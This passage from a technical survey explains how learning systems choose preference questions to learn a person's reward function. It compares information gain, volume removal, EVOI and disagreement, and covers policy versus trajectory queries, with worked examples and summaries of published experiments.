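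Suppose two hypotheses about a person are equally likely. The person picks option A with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Overall, A has a probability of 0.5, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Under either hypothesis alone, the answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Measuring how much the answer reduces the entropy of the belief about the hypotheses gives the same result. That entropy starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.47 bits, because one hypothesis rises to a probability of 0.9 whichever option the person picks.

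### Why two identical options can score highest

Now suppose the two options are identical. Both hypotheses predict that the person will pick A half the time. The answer still has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing which hypothesis was true would not reduce it, so the information gain is 0.

Neither uncertainty about the answer nor volume removal depends on whether the hypotheses make different predictions, because their formulas contain only the average prediction P(r | S). For comparisons, the two criteria always rank questions in the same order, since both rise as the average prediction approaches 50:50. The table applies all four criteria to the car example, using the logistic model with γ = 5.

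| Comparison | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Volume removal | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchback, sports car | 0.994 | 0.4955 | 0.133 | 0.434 |
| Saloon, sports car | 0.995 | 0.4964 | 0.043 | 0.127 |
| Two identical saloons | 1.000 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0 |

Uncertainty about the answer and volume removal rank the three questions in exactly the wrong order.

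In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues prove that a set of identical options maximizes volume removal under any belief. The squares of k probabilities that total 1 sum to at least 1/k, so volume removal cannot exceed 1 − 1/k. Identical options reach this limit because the person picks each with probability 1/k. The answer removes the same fraction of volume everywhere, so rescaling restores the original belief.

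Volume removal still worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that this was because the search programs failed to find the useless question. They tended to stop at a question that scored higher than similar questions but not highest overall, and such questions were often informative.

Questions about nearly identical options cause a similar problem. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but nobody could tell the two movements apart. Information gain is low for this question if the response model predicts that people choose almost at random between such similar options.

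Measuring disagreement between models avoids the problem only if the models predict probabilities. Some systems instead count how many models favour each option. Suppose one saloon scores 0.60 on both economy and power, and another scores 0.61 on economy and 0.59 on power. An economy-minded buyer slightly prefers the second and a power-minded buyer slightly prefers the first, so the vote is as split as it was for the hatchback and the sports car. But with γ = 5, both buyers would choose almost at random, and the information gain is below 0.001 bits.

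Even when hypotheses predict probabilities, disagreement and information gain can differ. If two equally likely hypotheses predict A with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the disagreement is 0.04 and the information gain is 0.12 bits. Predictions of 0.6 and 1.0 give the same disagreement but twice the information gain, 0.24 bits, because a choice of the other option would rule out the second hypothesis.

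### Testing whether easier questions teach more

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: a simple mathematical system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles. For each task, they created 100 simulated users with random weights, and each method chose its comparisons from the same pool of 500,000. They measured learning by the average cosine similarity between the true weights and samples from the belief, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

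Information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal". Users also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions than to those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than to random questions. The simulated users' mistakes followed the same response model that the system used to choose its questions, which favours a criterion that depends on predicting those mistakes.

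The researchers then tested both methods on people. Fifteen participants did the driving and tossing tasks in simulation, and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, half chosen by each method. The questions came in random order, and participants didn't know which method produced which question. After every question, they rated how easy it was to answer on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

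Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the driving and tossing tasks, they also said significantly less often that the options looked the same. The researchers then showed each person the best behaviour for these two tasks according to each set of answers, and people significantly preferred the one learned from the information-gain questions.

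These results are good evidence against volume removal but weaker evidence for careful selection in general, because the researchers didn't ask the participants any randomly chosen questions. They also asked the participants to rank the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, and ordinary users may be less sure of what they want.

### When to stop asking

Like EVOI, information gain is myopic when a system uses it to choose one question at a time. *Asking Easy Questions* originally claimed that the resulting sequence was guaranteed to be close to the best possible one, because information has diminishing returns. The following year, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) acknowledged in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that information gain has no such guarantee. Diminishing returns hold on average for a fixed list of questions, but a particular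 answer can make a later question more informative.

For example, suppose a buyer is one of three equally likely types and makes no mistakes. A comparison that separates type 2 from the other two has an information gain of 0.92 bits. If an earlier answer has ruled out type 1, the same comparison has a gain of 1 bit. Volume removal does have a guarantee for choosing one question at a time, but it covers only how much volume the answers remove, which Bıyık and colleagues point out implies little about learning.

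Bıyık and colleagues also propose a stopping rule. The designer gives each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the system stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. In their simulations, the rule stopped close to the best moment.

Their proof that this rule is optimal treats later questions as if the system had to fix them in advance. With the three types of buyer and a cost of 0.93 bits per question, the rule stops immediately, because the best comparison yields only 0.92 bits. If the system continues until it knows the type, it needs 1.67 questions on average, which cost 1.55 bits and yield 1.58. The net gain is only 0.03 bits here, so the rule is still a reasonable default, but it can stop too early.

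### Information gain or EVOI?

Suppose a film service has to choose between two films, one worth 1 to the viewer and the other worth 0, and has no idea which is which. A question whose answer identifies the better film without error provides one bit of information. It also raises the viewer's expected utility from 0.5, whichever film the service picks, to 1, so its expected value of information (EVOI) is 0.5.

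The service could instead ask which of two subtitle fonts the viewer prefers, where the better font is worth 0.01 and the other 0. The information gain is again one bit, but the answer raises the expected utility only from 0.005 to 0.01, so the EVOI is 0.005, one hundredth of the previous question's.

If the system has a single known decision to make, EVOI is the better criterion because it measures how much an answer is expected to improve that decision. But many systems learn a utility function to use it more than once, and the available options can change between uses. A robot may have to work in a new kitchen, and a shop's stock changes. If a car dealer has only white cars, for example, learning whether a customer prefers black or silver has an EVOI of zero, but the answer becomes useful if black and silver cars arrive next month.

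Information gain also rarely leaves the system without a question to ask. In the five-option example with γ = 1, half of the ten pairs have an EVOI of zero, but all ten have a positive information gain. When the options are behaviours, information gain is easier to calculate than EVOI, because EVOI requires finding the best behaviour after each possible answer, and each search can take hours.

The argument for information gain is weaker when many details of the reward will never matter. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, note that different weights often produce the same behaviour. Some weights may affect only a few rare trajectories. Information gain about w counts uncertainty about these weights like any other uncertainty, so the system can ask many questions about distinctions it will never use.

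### Asking only about what affects behaviour

Several methods try to keep some of information gain's flexibility without using queries to learn irrelevant details. They differ mainly in how the designer specifies which details are relevant.

Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, define a *decision region* as the set of all hypotheses under which a particular decision would succeed. The system can stop asking questions as soon as every remaining hypothesis lies inside a single region, even if it can't tell those hypotheses apart. In one of their examples, someone looking for a film would be happy with anything from the right genre, so the system needs to find only the genre, not a particular film.

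Suppose the dealer with white cars has four equally likely types of customer. Each type wants either economy or power and prefers either black or silver. The hatchback is the right car for both types that want economy, and the sports car is right for both that want power. If customers answer without mistakes, a question about engines and a question about colour each provide one bit of information.

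To choose between them, the algorithm lists every pair of customer types that need different cars. It weights each of the four pairs by the product of the two types' probabilities, here 1/16. An answer cuts a pair if it rules out at least one of the two types. Asking about engines cuts all four pairs, whichever answer the customer gives. Asking about colour leaves one pair, such as the economy-minded and power-minded customers who both prefer black. The algorithm therefore asks about engines and then stops.

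When decision regions overlap, considering hypotheses in pairs is not enough, because there may be a suitable car for any two of three customers but no car that suits all three. The algorithm instead lists groups of k hypotheses that no single decision would satisfy, where k depends on how much the regions overlap. Once the answers have ruled out at least one hypothesis in every group, one decision suits all the remaining hypotheses.

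Javdani and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs, on average, at most k ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. In the example, k is 2 and p is 1/4, so the limit is 3.8 times, although the algorithm finds the best strategy. The theory assumes error-free answers, which is a serious limitation when the answers are people's preferences. It also treats each decision as either right or wrong, so a slightly worse car and a useless one both count as failures.

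For robots, listing all the possible decisions is usually impossible, because there are too many policies. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, compare a few promising ones instead:

1. Draw several reward functions from the belief and find a good policy for each.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
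3. Ask the question that provides the most information about that difference.

If the belief about rewards is a normal distribution, each step of the comparison needs only a variance. The second step picks the two policies whose difference has the highest variance, and the third picks the question expected to reduce that variance the most.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for someone but can move only four steps. Two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only has to choose between the apple and the corn. It can ask the person to rate each food. A robot that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four foods, while one that tries to find the best route needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

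In a larger test, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated short clips of their behaviour, and each robot learned from 20 ratings. The table shows how much less return the resulting policy got than a policy trained on the true reward, so lower numbers are better.

| Method for choosing questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
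| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information-directed, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information-directed, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by ordinary information gain did no better than choosing them at random. It spread the questions along the whole corridor, while the information-directed method started with questions near the starting position and chose ones farther along as the robot learned to move. The better policies did not require a reward function that was more accurate overall.

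The results were less clear on other tasks. In a driving simulation, the advantage over ordinary information gain was small. On a set of standard robotics tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons, the information-directed method learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few, including one with a running robot. The method is also slow, with runs on the swimming task taking about 40 hours with frequent updates, compared with two to three hours for the simpler methods. Lindner and colleagues say it may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in other environments, because it selects questions for information that matters in one environment.

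Ellis and colleagues let the designer specify what matters. The designer supplies an alignment function f(w, w′), which is high when two reward functions agree in the ways that the designer cares about. For example, it could measure whether they rank a list of trajectories in the same order. The system then looks for a question after which two random draws from the belief are likely to agree:

score(S) = Σ E[P(r | S, w) P(r | S, w′) f(w, w′)] / P(r | S), summing over the answers r

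E averages over independent draws of w and w′ from the current belief. By Bayes' rule, the updated probabilities of w and w′ each contain a factor of 1/P(r | S). The formula weights each answer by its probability, P(r | S), which cancels one of these factors. The system can therefore score every question using samples from its current belief, without drawing new samples for each possible answer.

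For the dealer, f could be 1 if two customers need the same car and 0 if they don't. Before any question, two randomly drawn customers need the same car half the time. After the question about engines they always do, so that question scores 1. After the question about colour they still do only half the time, so it scores 0.5. If the dealer expects a delivery of black and silver cars, f can include colour too.

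Ordinary information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief assigns to w. The system then chooses questions to concentrate its belief as much as possible, regardless of how this affects behaviour.

Ellis and colleagues tested three alignment functions on simulated users whose preferences the system had to learn in one setting and apply in another. In the first test, the features had different distributions in the two settings. In the second, the system learned a reward for where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient with one model of robot arm, then applied it to another model. In the third, it used a Reddit forum for veterinary questions to learn what makes a good comment, then applied this to a philosophy forum. Their method beat information gain in all three tests, including on measures its questions were not chosen to improve.

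The comparison is not entirely fair, because their method could use examples from the new setting and information gain could not. But the method is meant to use such examples, since designers often know where they will use a reward function. Choosing the right alignment function can be hard. On the Reddit comments, a function based on predicting people's choices eventually did better than one based on ranking, even when the researchers measured success by the ranking function.

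### Calculating the criteria for neural networks

Information gain is an average over the belief, so a program usually estimates it from M random samples:

I(S) ≈ (1/M) Σ Σ P(r | S, wₘ) log₂ [P(r | S, wₘ) / average of P(r | S, w) over the samples]

The sums run over the answers and the samples, which is manageable when w has a few components. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) extended active questioning to Gaussian processes, which are more flexible because they don't need the reward to be a weighted sum of features. A neural network is harder to handle, because even a small one has thousands of weights and the belief has to represent which combinations of them are plausible.

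Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem in 2017 by training three networks, each on a different random resample of the answers. They generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. They suggested that the expected value of information would be the ideal criterion for choosing pairs.

They also tested whether choosing pairs by disagreement helped, by comparing it with choosing pairs at random in the same system. They used simulated answers, with five runs for each robotics task and three for each Atari game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing at random. Three networks provide only a rough estimate of uncertainty, and networks can also disagree about clips that have little to do with good behaviour. Either could explain the worse results, but the experiment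 doesn't distinguish between them.

An ensemble also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to train every network in it. Lindner and colleagues trained one network and treated only its last layer as uncertain. They represented their uncertainty about that layer's weights with a normal distribution centred on the best fit, a method called the Laplace approximation.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep the whole network uncertain but allow it to vary in only 200 directions. Their networks have about 5,000 weights. A normal distribution over all of them would need a table of about 25 million variances and covariances, while 200 directions need only 40,000. The method works as follows:

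1. Train one network on a small set of initial answers and record its weights after each step.
2. Find the 200 directions in which the weights moved most during training.
3. Represent the belief as a normal distribution over how far to move from the trained network in each direction.
4. Draw 100 networks from this distribution and use them to find the question with the highest information gain.
5. Update the distribution with the person's answer, then return to step 4.

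The update uses an *extended Kalman filter*, which approximates the curved response model with a straight line near the current estimate, so the new distribution has a simple formula. Each update uses only the latest answer, while the comparison methods retrain on all the answers so far.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 datasets of simulated walking, hand movement and maze navigation. The system could ask 60 questions, and a program gave noisy answers based on the true reward. Zhou and Biyik compared the method with an ensemble of five networks, the Laplace approximation, a slower sampling method for the last layer, and *dropout*, which produces different predictions by randomly switching off parts of one network. On average across the datasets, the method predicted unseen answers at least as well as each alternative. It ran about five times faster than the ensemble and more than 40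 times faster than the slower sampling method.

They also compared three ways of choosing questions: information gain, disagreement, and uncertainty about the answer. Only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five ways of representing the belief. This fits the results of Christiano and colleagues and suggests that a poor criterion can cancel out the benefit of choosing questions instead of picking them at random.

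However, much of the new method's advantage came from how it learned from the answers, since it matched or beat the alternatives on average even with random questions. Its more accurate predictions also made little difference to behaviour. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all the methods, and did as well as or slightly worse than a policy trained on the true reward.

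The method is meant to learn one person's preferences. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent a belief that people fall into two groups with opposite tastes. None of the five methods predicted well on answers from many human annotators. Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether their approach will work for reward models as large as today's language models. Some methods for those models use Fisher-information designs instead, which a later section covers.

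## Comparing policies or comparing trajectories

A car buyer compares the same cars that the dealer can sell, but what a person can judge about a robot may differ from what the robot needs. The robot needs a policy, which covers every state it might meet, while a person can most easily watch a trajectory. A query set could contain either. For example, a cleaning robot could ask its owner to choose between two complete rules for cleaning the house, or between two recordings of it cleaning the kitchen. In theory, policies make better questions, but most researchers show trajectories.

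### Why questions about decisions are enough

In *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) compared *decision queries* with all other questions that have k possible answers. A robotic car using a decision query would list k of the decisions it could make and ask its passenger which is best. It could instead ask whether arriving ten minutes earlier is better than saving a dollar, or whether the reward for reaching some state is above 0.5. They proved that, whatever the car believes, the best decision query has an expected value of information (EVOI) at least as high as that of any other question with k answers.

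The proof uses the same replacement step as query iteration, but the original question doesn't have to be about options. For any question with k answers, we can find the best decision after each answer and ask the person to choose among those k decisions instead. As before, their favourite is worth at least as much to them as any average of the k decisions.

This requires a finite number of decisions, and the learner must be free to ask about any of them. The person must also answer the decision query without mistakes, even though the proof allows mistakes in answers to the original question. If people can reliably weigh ten minutes against a dollar but often misjudge whole travel plans, the simpler question may be better.

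The result also covers only one question. Suppose a learner has four possible decisions, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 in an unknown order, and can ask for two comparisons. If it compares single decisions, it can at most find the best of three, which is worth 2.75 on average. If it first asks which of two pairs contains the best decision, then asks the person to choose within that pair, it always gets 3. Cohn and colleagues prove that these *decision-set queries* are enough for any number of questions. But with ten comparisons, the first might have to compare two sets of 512 decisions each. Cohn and colleagues accept that people would struggle with such questions unless the sets matched familiar categories.

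Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, applied the single-question result to robots. A robot decides which policy to follow, so no question with k answers is better than the best question that asks the operator to choose among k policies. They assume that the robot knows how its actions affect the world and has a finite list of candidate reward functions with a probability for each. They also assume that the human operator knows what they want and answers one question without error.

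### Finding good policies without listing them

A problem with 20 states and four actions has 4²⁰, or about 10¹², deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state). They form about 6 × 10²³ pairs, too many for a program to score them all, even for a problem this small. The same problem has only 4¹⁰, or about 10⁶, action sequences of length 10.

Fortunately, finding the best single policy under an uncertain reward is no harder than ordinary planning. Let μ(π) be the expected total of each feature when the robot follows policy π. With a linear reward, the policy's value to a person with weights w is w · μ(π), and its expected value under the belief is

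Σ P(w) [w · μ(π)] = w̄ · μ(π)

where w̄ is the average of the weights. The robot can therefore plan as if the average reward were the true one. If a clean kitchen is worth 10 points with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4, the robot should plan as if it were worth 6. To plan ten steps ahead in the 20-state problem, a program works backwards from the last step. For each step, state and action, it averages over up to 20 next states, which takes about 10 × 20 × 4 × 20 = 16,000 small calculations.

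One round of query iteration has to find the best policy after each of the k possible answers, so it needs k planning problems, or about 32,000 calculations for a pair. Zhang and colleagues instead build the query set greedily. The robot starts with the best policy for the average reward. It then looks for the policy π that adds most to the expected utility of selection (EUS):

gain = Σ P(r) max(0, V(π, r) − m(r))

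V(π, r) is the value of π under candidate reward r, and m(r) is the value of the best policy already in the set.

The maximum in this formula prevents ordinary planning. A new policy gets credit only under the rewards where it beats the existing ones, and the robot doesn't know in advance which those will be. If it did, it could average the rewards in that group and plan as before. With ten candidates there are 1,023 possible groups. Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of group to a *mixed integer linear program*, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. It has three kinds of unknown:

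- x(s, a), the expected number of times the new policy takes action a in state s
- z(r), a switch for each candidate reward, set to 0 or 1
- y(r), the improvement that the new policy gets credit for under each reward

The program chooses the group and the policy together to maximise Σ P(r) y(r). If z(r) = 1, then y(r) is at most Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) − m(r), which is the new policy's real advantage and may be negative. If z(r) = 0, then y(r) is at most zero. A further constraint lets the robot act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there, which keeps the behaviour physically possible.

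By the same reasoning, every policy in the best query set must be optimal for the average reward of some group of candidates. Otherwise, the robot could replace it with the best policy for the group that picks it. Checking groups instead of policies is feasible when there are few candidates. With many, even the integer program may take too long, because its worst-case time grows rapidly with the number of switches.

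The guarantee for recommendation sets also holds for the greedy set, so a greedy pair achieves at least 75% of the best EUS. Because the best EUS equals the best expected posterior utility (EPU), the guarantee also compares the greedy set with the best possible k-answer question of any kind. Zhang and colleagues' experiments include penalties, so the guarantee applies there only after adding a constant that makes every value non-negative.

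They tested the construction on a robot collecting rocks on a 5 × 30 grid. The robot always moves north, straight or diagonally, and 5% of the time its direction is random. Each candidate reward gives a positive value to a different group of rocks and −1 to all the others. In one setting, the positive value is 1 for every candidate. In another, it is 2 for half of the candidates. In the last, it is 5 for a single candidate.

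With ten candidates and pairs of policies, the greedy method found a pair close to the best one in much less computing time. The researchers also tried drawing random groups of candidates, planning for each group's average reward, and keeping the best pair. Greedy selection always beat the best of ten random draws. In the last setting it also beat the best of 50 and matched the optimal pair, because random draws seldom produced a policy that went after the few valuable rocks.

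### What a trajectory hides and a policy obscures

The theory favours comparing policies, but it doesn't account for how hard they are for a person to judge. A policy for 20 states is a table with 20 rows, and the reader has to imagine how the rows combine into behaviour. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) ask how anyone could judge the safety of a car from a list of states and actions such as "turning left". If the policy is a neural network, there is no table to read.

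A trajectory is easy to watch but shows only part of the policy. In the 20-state problem, a trajectory of ten actions shows what the robot does in at most ten states. It gives no evidence about the other ten or more, so if actions have predictable results, at least 4¹⁰ (about a million) deterministic policies would produce the same trajectory.

Luck can also make comparisons of single trajectories misleading. In an example from Shao and colleagues, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. A comparison of single trips will usually show a 40-minute drive and a one-hour subway ride. Most people would pick the drive, including those who would rather take the subway every time than risk missing a flight.

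To see what the learner loses, suppose that a good drive is worth 1 to the traveller, a three-hour drive 0, and the subway something between 0.8 and 1, with every value equally likely. Always driving is worth 0.9, and so, on average, is always taking the subway. If people make no mistakes, every traveller gives the same answers about single trips, so these questions have an EVOI of zero. Asking the traveller to choose between the two policies raises the expected value from 0.9 to 0.925. (With logistic mistakes, single trips would reveal a little, because travellers who like the subway more would pick it slightly more often.)

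The learner can also mistake the effects of a bad policy for bad luck. If people judge behaviour by its regret, their answers depend on which policy produced a trajectory. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) describes learners that treat every trajectory as if it came from an optimal policy. When a bad policy produces a bad result, such a learner attributes the result to chance and forms a distorted model of the environment. The paper proposes labelling each trajectory with the policy that produced it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this confusion doesn't arise when actions have fully predictable results, and argues that regret is still a useful target there.

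Shao and colleagues propose an option between comparing policies and comparing single trajectories, which is to represent each policy by a small set of weighted trajectories. The airport drive becomes "40 minutes, 90% of the time; three hours, 10% of the time". If the reward has n features, n + 1 weighted trajectories can always reproduce the policy's expected total on every feature exactly. Their algorithm starts with one-step trajectories. It extends each by every possible next state, calculates the feature totals the policy would be expected to collect from there on, and adjusts the weights so that only n + 1 trajectories are needed, repeating these steps until the trajectories are complete. With 20 states and three features, it never handles more than 80 partial trajectories at once, although there are about 10¹³ possible sequences of ten states.

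Showing a random sample of trajectories would be easier, but Shao and colleagues point out that a sample can miss rare events. If a policy crashes the car once in 10,000 trips, a sample of 100 trips has a 99% chance of including no crash, which would leave a person who cares only about safety with no basis for choosing between policies.

A weakness of the weighted sets is that they preserve averages but not probabilities. Suppose a drive takes 30 minutes half the time, 50 minutes 40% of the time and three hours 10% of the time, for an average of 53 minutes. If travel time is the only feature, two trajectories are enough to preserve that average. The set could pair the three-hour trip with the 30-minute trip, giving the long trip a weight of about 15%, or with the 50-minute trip, giving it a weight of about 2%. A traveller who reads these weights as probabilities will overestimate the chance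 of a three-hour trip in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

Shao and colleagues can recover the weights w from comparisons between policies, and the number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The learner picks a benchmark policy, then asks the person to compare other policies with a gamble that follows the benchmark with probability α and otherwise does nothing. It repeatedly halves the range of possible α until the person can't tell which option is better, and α is then the ratio of the two policies' values. Ten halvings narrow the ratio to about a thousandth of its original range, so three features, with two unknown ratios, take around 20 comparisons. This is very efficient in theory, but I doubt many travellers could say whether they prefer the subway or a 70% chance of driving with a 30% chance of staying at home.

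*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) describes a simpler version, in which people compare two groups of trajectories instead of two single trajectories. This makes the difference between the underlying behaviours clearer.

### Turning a policy query into a trajectory query

Zhang and colleagues keep the policy query but never show it to anyone. The robot works out which policies it would like to ask about, then looks for the trajectory query whose answer best predicts what the person would have said. They call this *query projection*. If q* is the policy query and q a possible trajectory query, the robot looks for the q with the lowest value of

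H(q* | q) = Σ P(answer j to q) H(answer to q* | answer j to q)

This is the uncertainty about the answer to the policy query that would remain after the person had answered the trajectory query.

For example, suppose there are five equally likely types of driver, and only one wants to hit other cars. The answer to the policy query, whether the car should hit or avoid others, has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Comparing a trajectory that hits a car with one that swerves around it reduces the entropy to 0 bits. But it stays at 0.72 bits if the two trajectories swerve left and right and the aggressive driver is equally likely to pick either.

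Searching every set of trajectories would take too long, so the robot uses a shortcut:

1. For each policy in q*, list the candidate rewards under which it is the best of the k.
2. Pick one reward from each list and find its optimal policy.
3. From each possible starting state, run these k policies for a few steps and estimate how much uncertainty about q* the answer would leave.
4. Show the trajectories from the state where the least uncertainty remains.

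(The article tells the robot to maximise this last quantity, which must be a slip, since its own definition calls for the minimum.)

The second step avoids running the policies in q* themselves. Each of these policies is a compromise for a group of rewards, and may look unlike anything an operator would want. This matters because Zhang and colleagues, like Wilson and colleagues, assume that people pick the trajectory closest to what they would have done.

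On the rock-collecting task, they compared projection with two methods from Wilson and colleagues, described below, and with random trajectories. The trajectories were four steps long, and each result is an average over 40 random arrangements of rocks. When the operator chose between two trajectories, projection had the highest EVOI of the trajectory methods, with either five or ten candidate rewards. Its lead was larger when some rocks were worth more than others, because Wilson and colleagues' methods are designed to reduce uncertainty about the reward in general, including uncertainty that matters little.

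Careful selection helped less with larger query sets, since a large set is informative even without it. Trajectories also fell further behind policies as the sets grew. With ten candidates and sets of eight, it is hard to find eight short trajectories from one state that are as informative as eight policies.

The researchers also tried a driving task with five types of driver, some of whom wanted to hit other cars or change lanes dangerously. With pairs, projection did as well as the policy query it imitated. One rival method tended to compare the leftmost trajectory with the rightmost, both of which avoid the other car.

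Projection is meant for a robot that can ask very few questions. Zhang and colleagues found that it still worked best with a few questions, but other methods did about as well when the robot could ask more. If the number of questions is about log₂ of the number of candidates (between three and four for ten candidates), the robot does well simply by ruling out half of the remaining candidates with each question.

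### APRIL

The integer program needs a list of states and a model of the world. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had neither in *APRIL*, because they wanted to train swarms of robots. An expert can see whether a swarm is doing well but can't write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what each one should do.

Akrour and colleagues use small neural networks as policies, with 37 weights in one task and 397 in another. People's preferences are hard to learn in terms of these weights, because a tiny change in them can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which alters the rest of its trajectory. The program therefore groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, and describes a trajectory by the fraction of time the robot spends in each. Utility is a weighted sum of these fractions, so the program learns preferences over behaviour while searching over networks.

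At each step, the robot performs one new trajectory and the expert compares it with the best so far. This is a comparison with one of its options already fixed. If u is the new trajectory and b the best so far, the EUS is the average of max(w · u, w · b) over all the weights w that fit the earlier answers. Calculating that average is impractical when w has many components, so APRIL uses two approximations:

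- It splits the possible weights into those that favour u and those that favour b, and represents each part by a single point, w⁺ or w⁻. This point is roughly the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the part.
- It estimates the probability of each part from how tightly the answers constrain it. The measure, F, comes from the calculation that finds the point, and is larger when the part is narrower.

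The approximate score of a policy is then the average, over trajectories u that it might produce, of

(w⁺ · u) / F(w⁺) + (w⁻ · b) / F(w⁻)

With these shortcuts, APRIL loses the performance guarantee of greedy selection by EUS. It also differs from EUS in a subtler way, because its score averages over trajectories after the expert's choice rather than before. Suppose a policy is equally likely to produce a trajectory worth 1 or one worth 0, and the best trajectory so far is worth 0.5. Even with exact calculations, the policy would score 0.75, since the expert would keep the better trajectory in each case. But the robot can't choose which trajectory the policy produces, so following the policy is worth only 0.5 on average.

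In a test with 1,000 artificial options, selecting with the approximate score worked nearly as well as selecting with an estimate of EUS based on 10,000 samples. The approximate score performed worse as the number of features rose from 10 to 100, and random selection became more competitive.

Akrour and colleagues then compared APRIL with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. In one task, the policy sets a cancer patient's drug dose each month for a year, and a simulated expert prefers the trajectory that ends with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in its second round, and APRIL caught up after about 15 comparisons. In the other, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Inverse reinforcement learning took seven rounds on average, and APRIL again caught up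 after about 15 comparisons.

Matching a method that starts with an expert demonstration took only fifteen one-bit answers. However, the experts in these tests were programs that never made a mistake, and both tasks have only two inputs and one output.

### Short trajectories on which likely policies disagree

APRIL shows the expert a complete attempt at the task. Wilson and colleagues prefer short excerpts, because people can take them in more easily. They also skip the reward function and keep a belief about the expert's policy itself. This gives them a simple way to generate questions, which they call *query by disagreement*:

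1. Draw a starting state from a distribution that the designer supplies.
2. Draw two policies from the belief.
3. Run both from that state in a simulator and measure the average distance between their trajectories.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, show the expert one trajectory from each. Otherwise, try another state.

The threshold comes from the probit response model and equals 1.64 times the standard deviation of the expert's error. If one of the two policies is exactly what the expert wants and always behaves the same way, the expert should therefore pick its trajectory about 95% of the time. As a result, the method favours questions that are easy to answer.

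Their other method, *expected belief change*, generates many candidate questions in the same way and keeps the one whose answer should move the belief furthest. For each answer y, it adds up the changes in the probabilities of all the policies, then averages over the answers:

Σ P(y) ∫ |P(θ | y) − P(θ)| dθ

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. If two policies are equally likely, and either answer would raise the probability of one to 0.9, each probability changes by 0.4 and the score is 0.8. Two identical trajectories score zero.

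Wilson and colleagues tested both methods on four standard control problems, with a program answering as the expert. On the hill-climbing car, random selection needed more than 500 answers to match the performance of expected belief change with 50. Careful selection also helped much with balancing a pole on a cart. In both tasks, many different policies behave almost identically, so the two members of a random pair were hard to tell apart and later questions tended to repeat earlier ones.

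On the other two problems, careful selection was only slightly better than random. One was a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand, and 25 answers to random questions were enough to solve it. The other was balancing a bicycle. Most starting positions lead to a fall whatever the rider does, so Wilson and colleagues used only positions close to upright. With that restriction, almost any pair of trajectories shows which policy balances better, which left little for careful selection to improve.

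Expected belief change did slightly better than disagreement on every problem except the bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute. Neither method has a guarantee like the one for greedy policy queries. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves guarantees for a related approach in which the learner uses randomness to explore. The proofs assume that the learner can solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem for any given reward.

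### Asking about what the agent does now

Larger systems usually collect trajectories while the agent trains, and many store them all in a *replay buffer*, which then serves as the candidate pool. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that selection by disagreement often picks behaviour from this pool that the current policy would rarely produce. People's answers to these queries may improve the reward estimate overall, but not in the states where the agent is trying to decide what to do. They give the example of a robot that is learning to pick up blocks and receives advice about not harming people.

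The same concern led to information-directed reward learning, but the remedy here is much cruder. The system picks comparisons at random from the agent's most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. Because it doesn't measure uncertainty, it needs only one reward network, while earlier methods train three.

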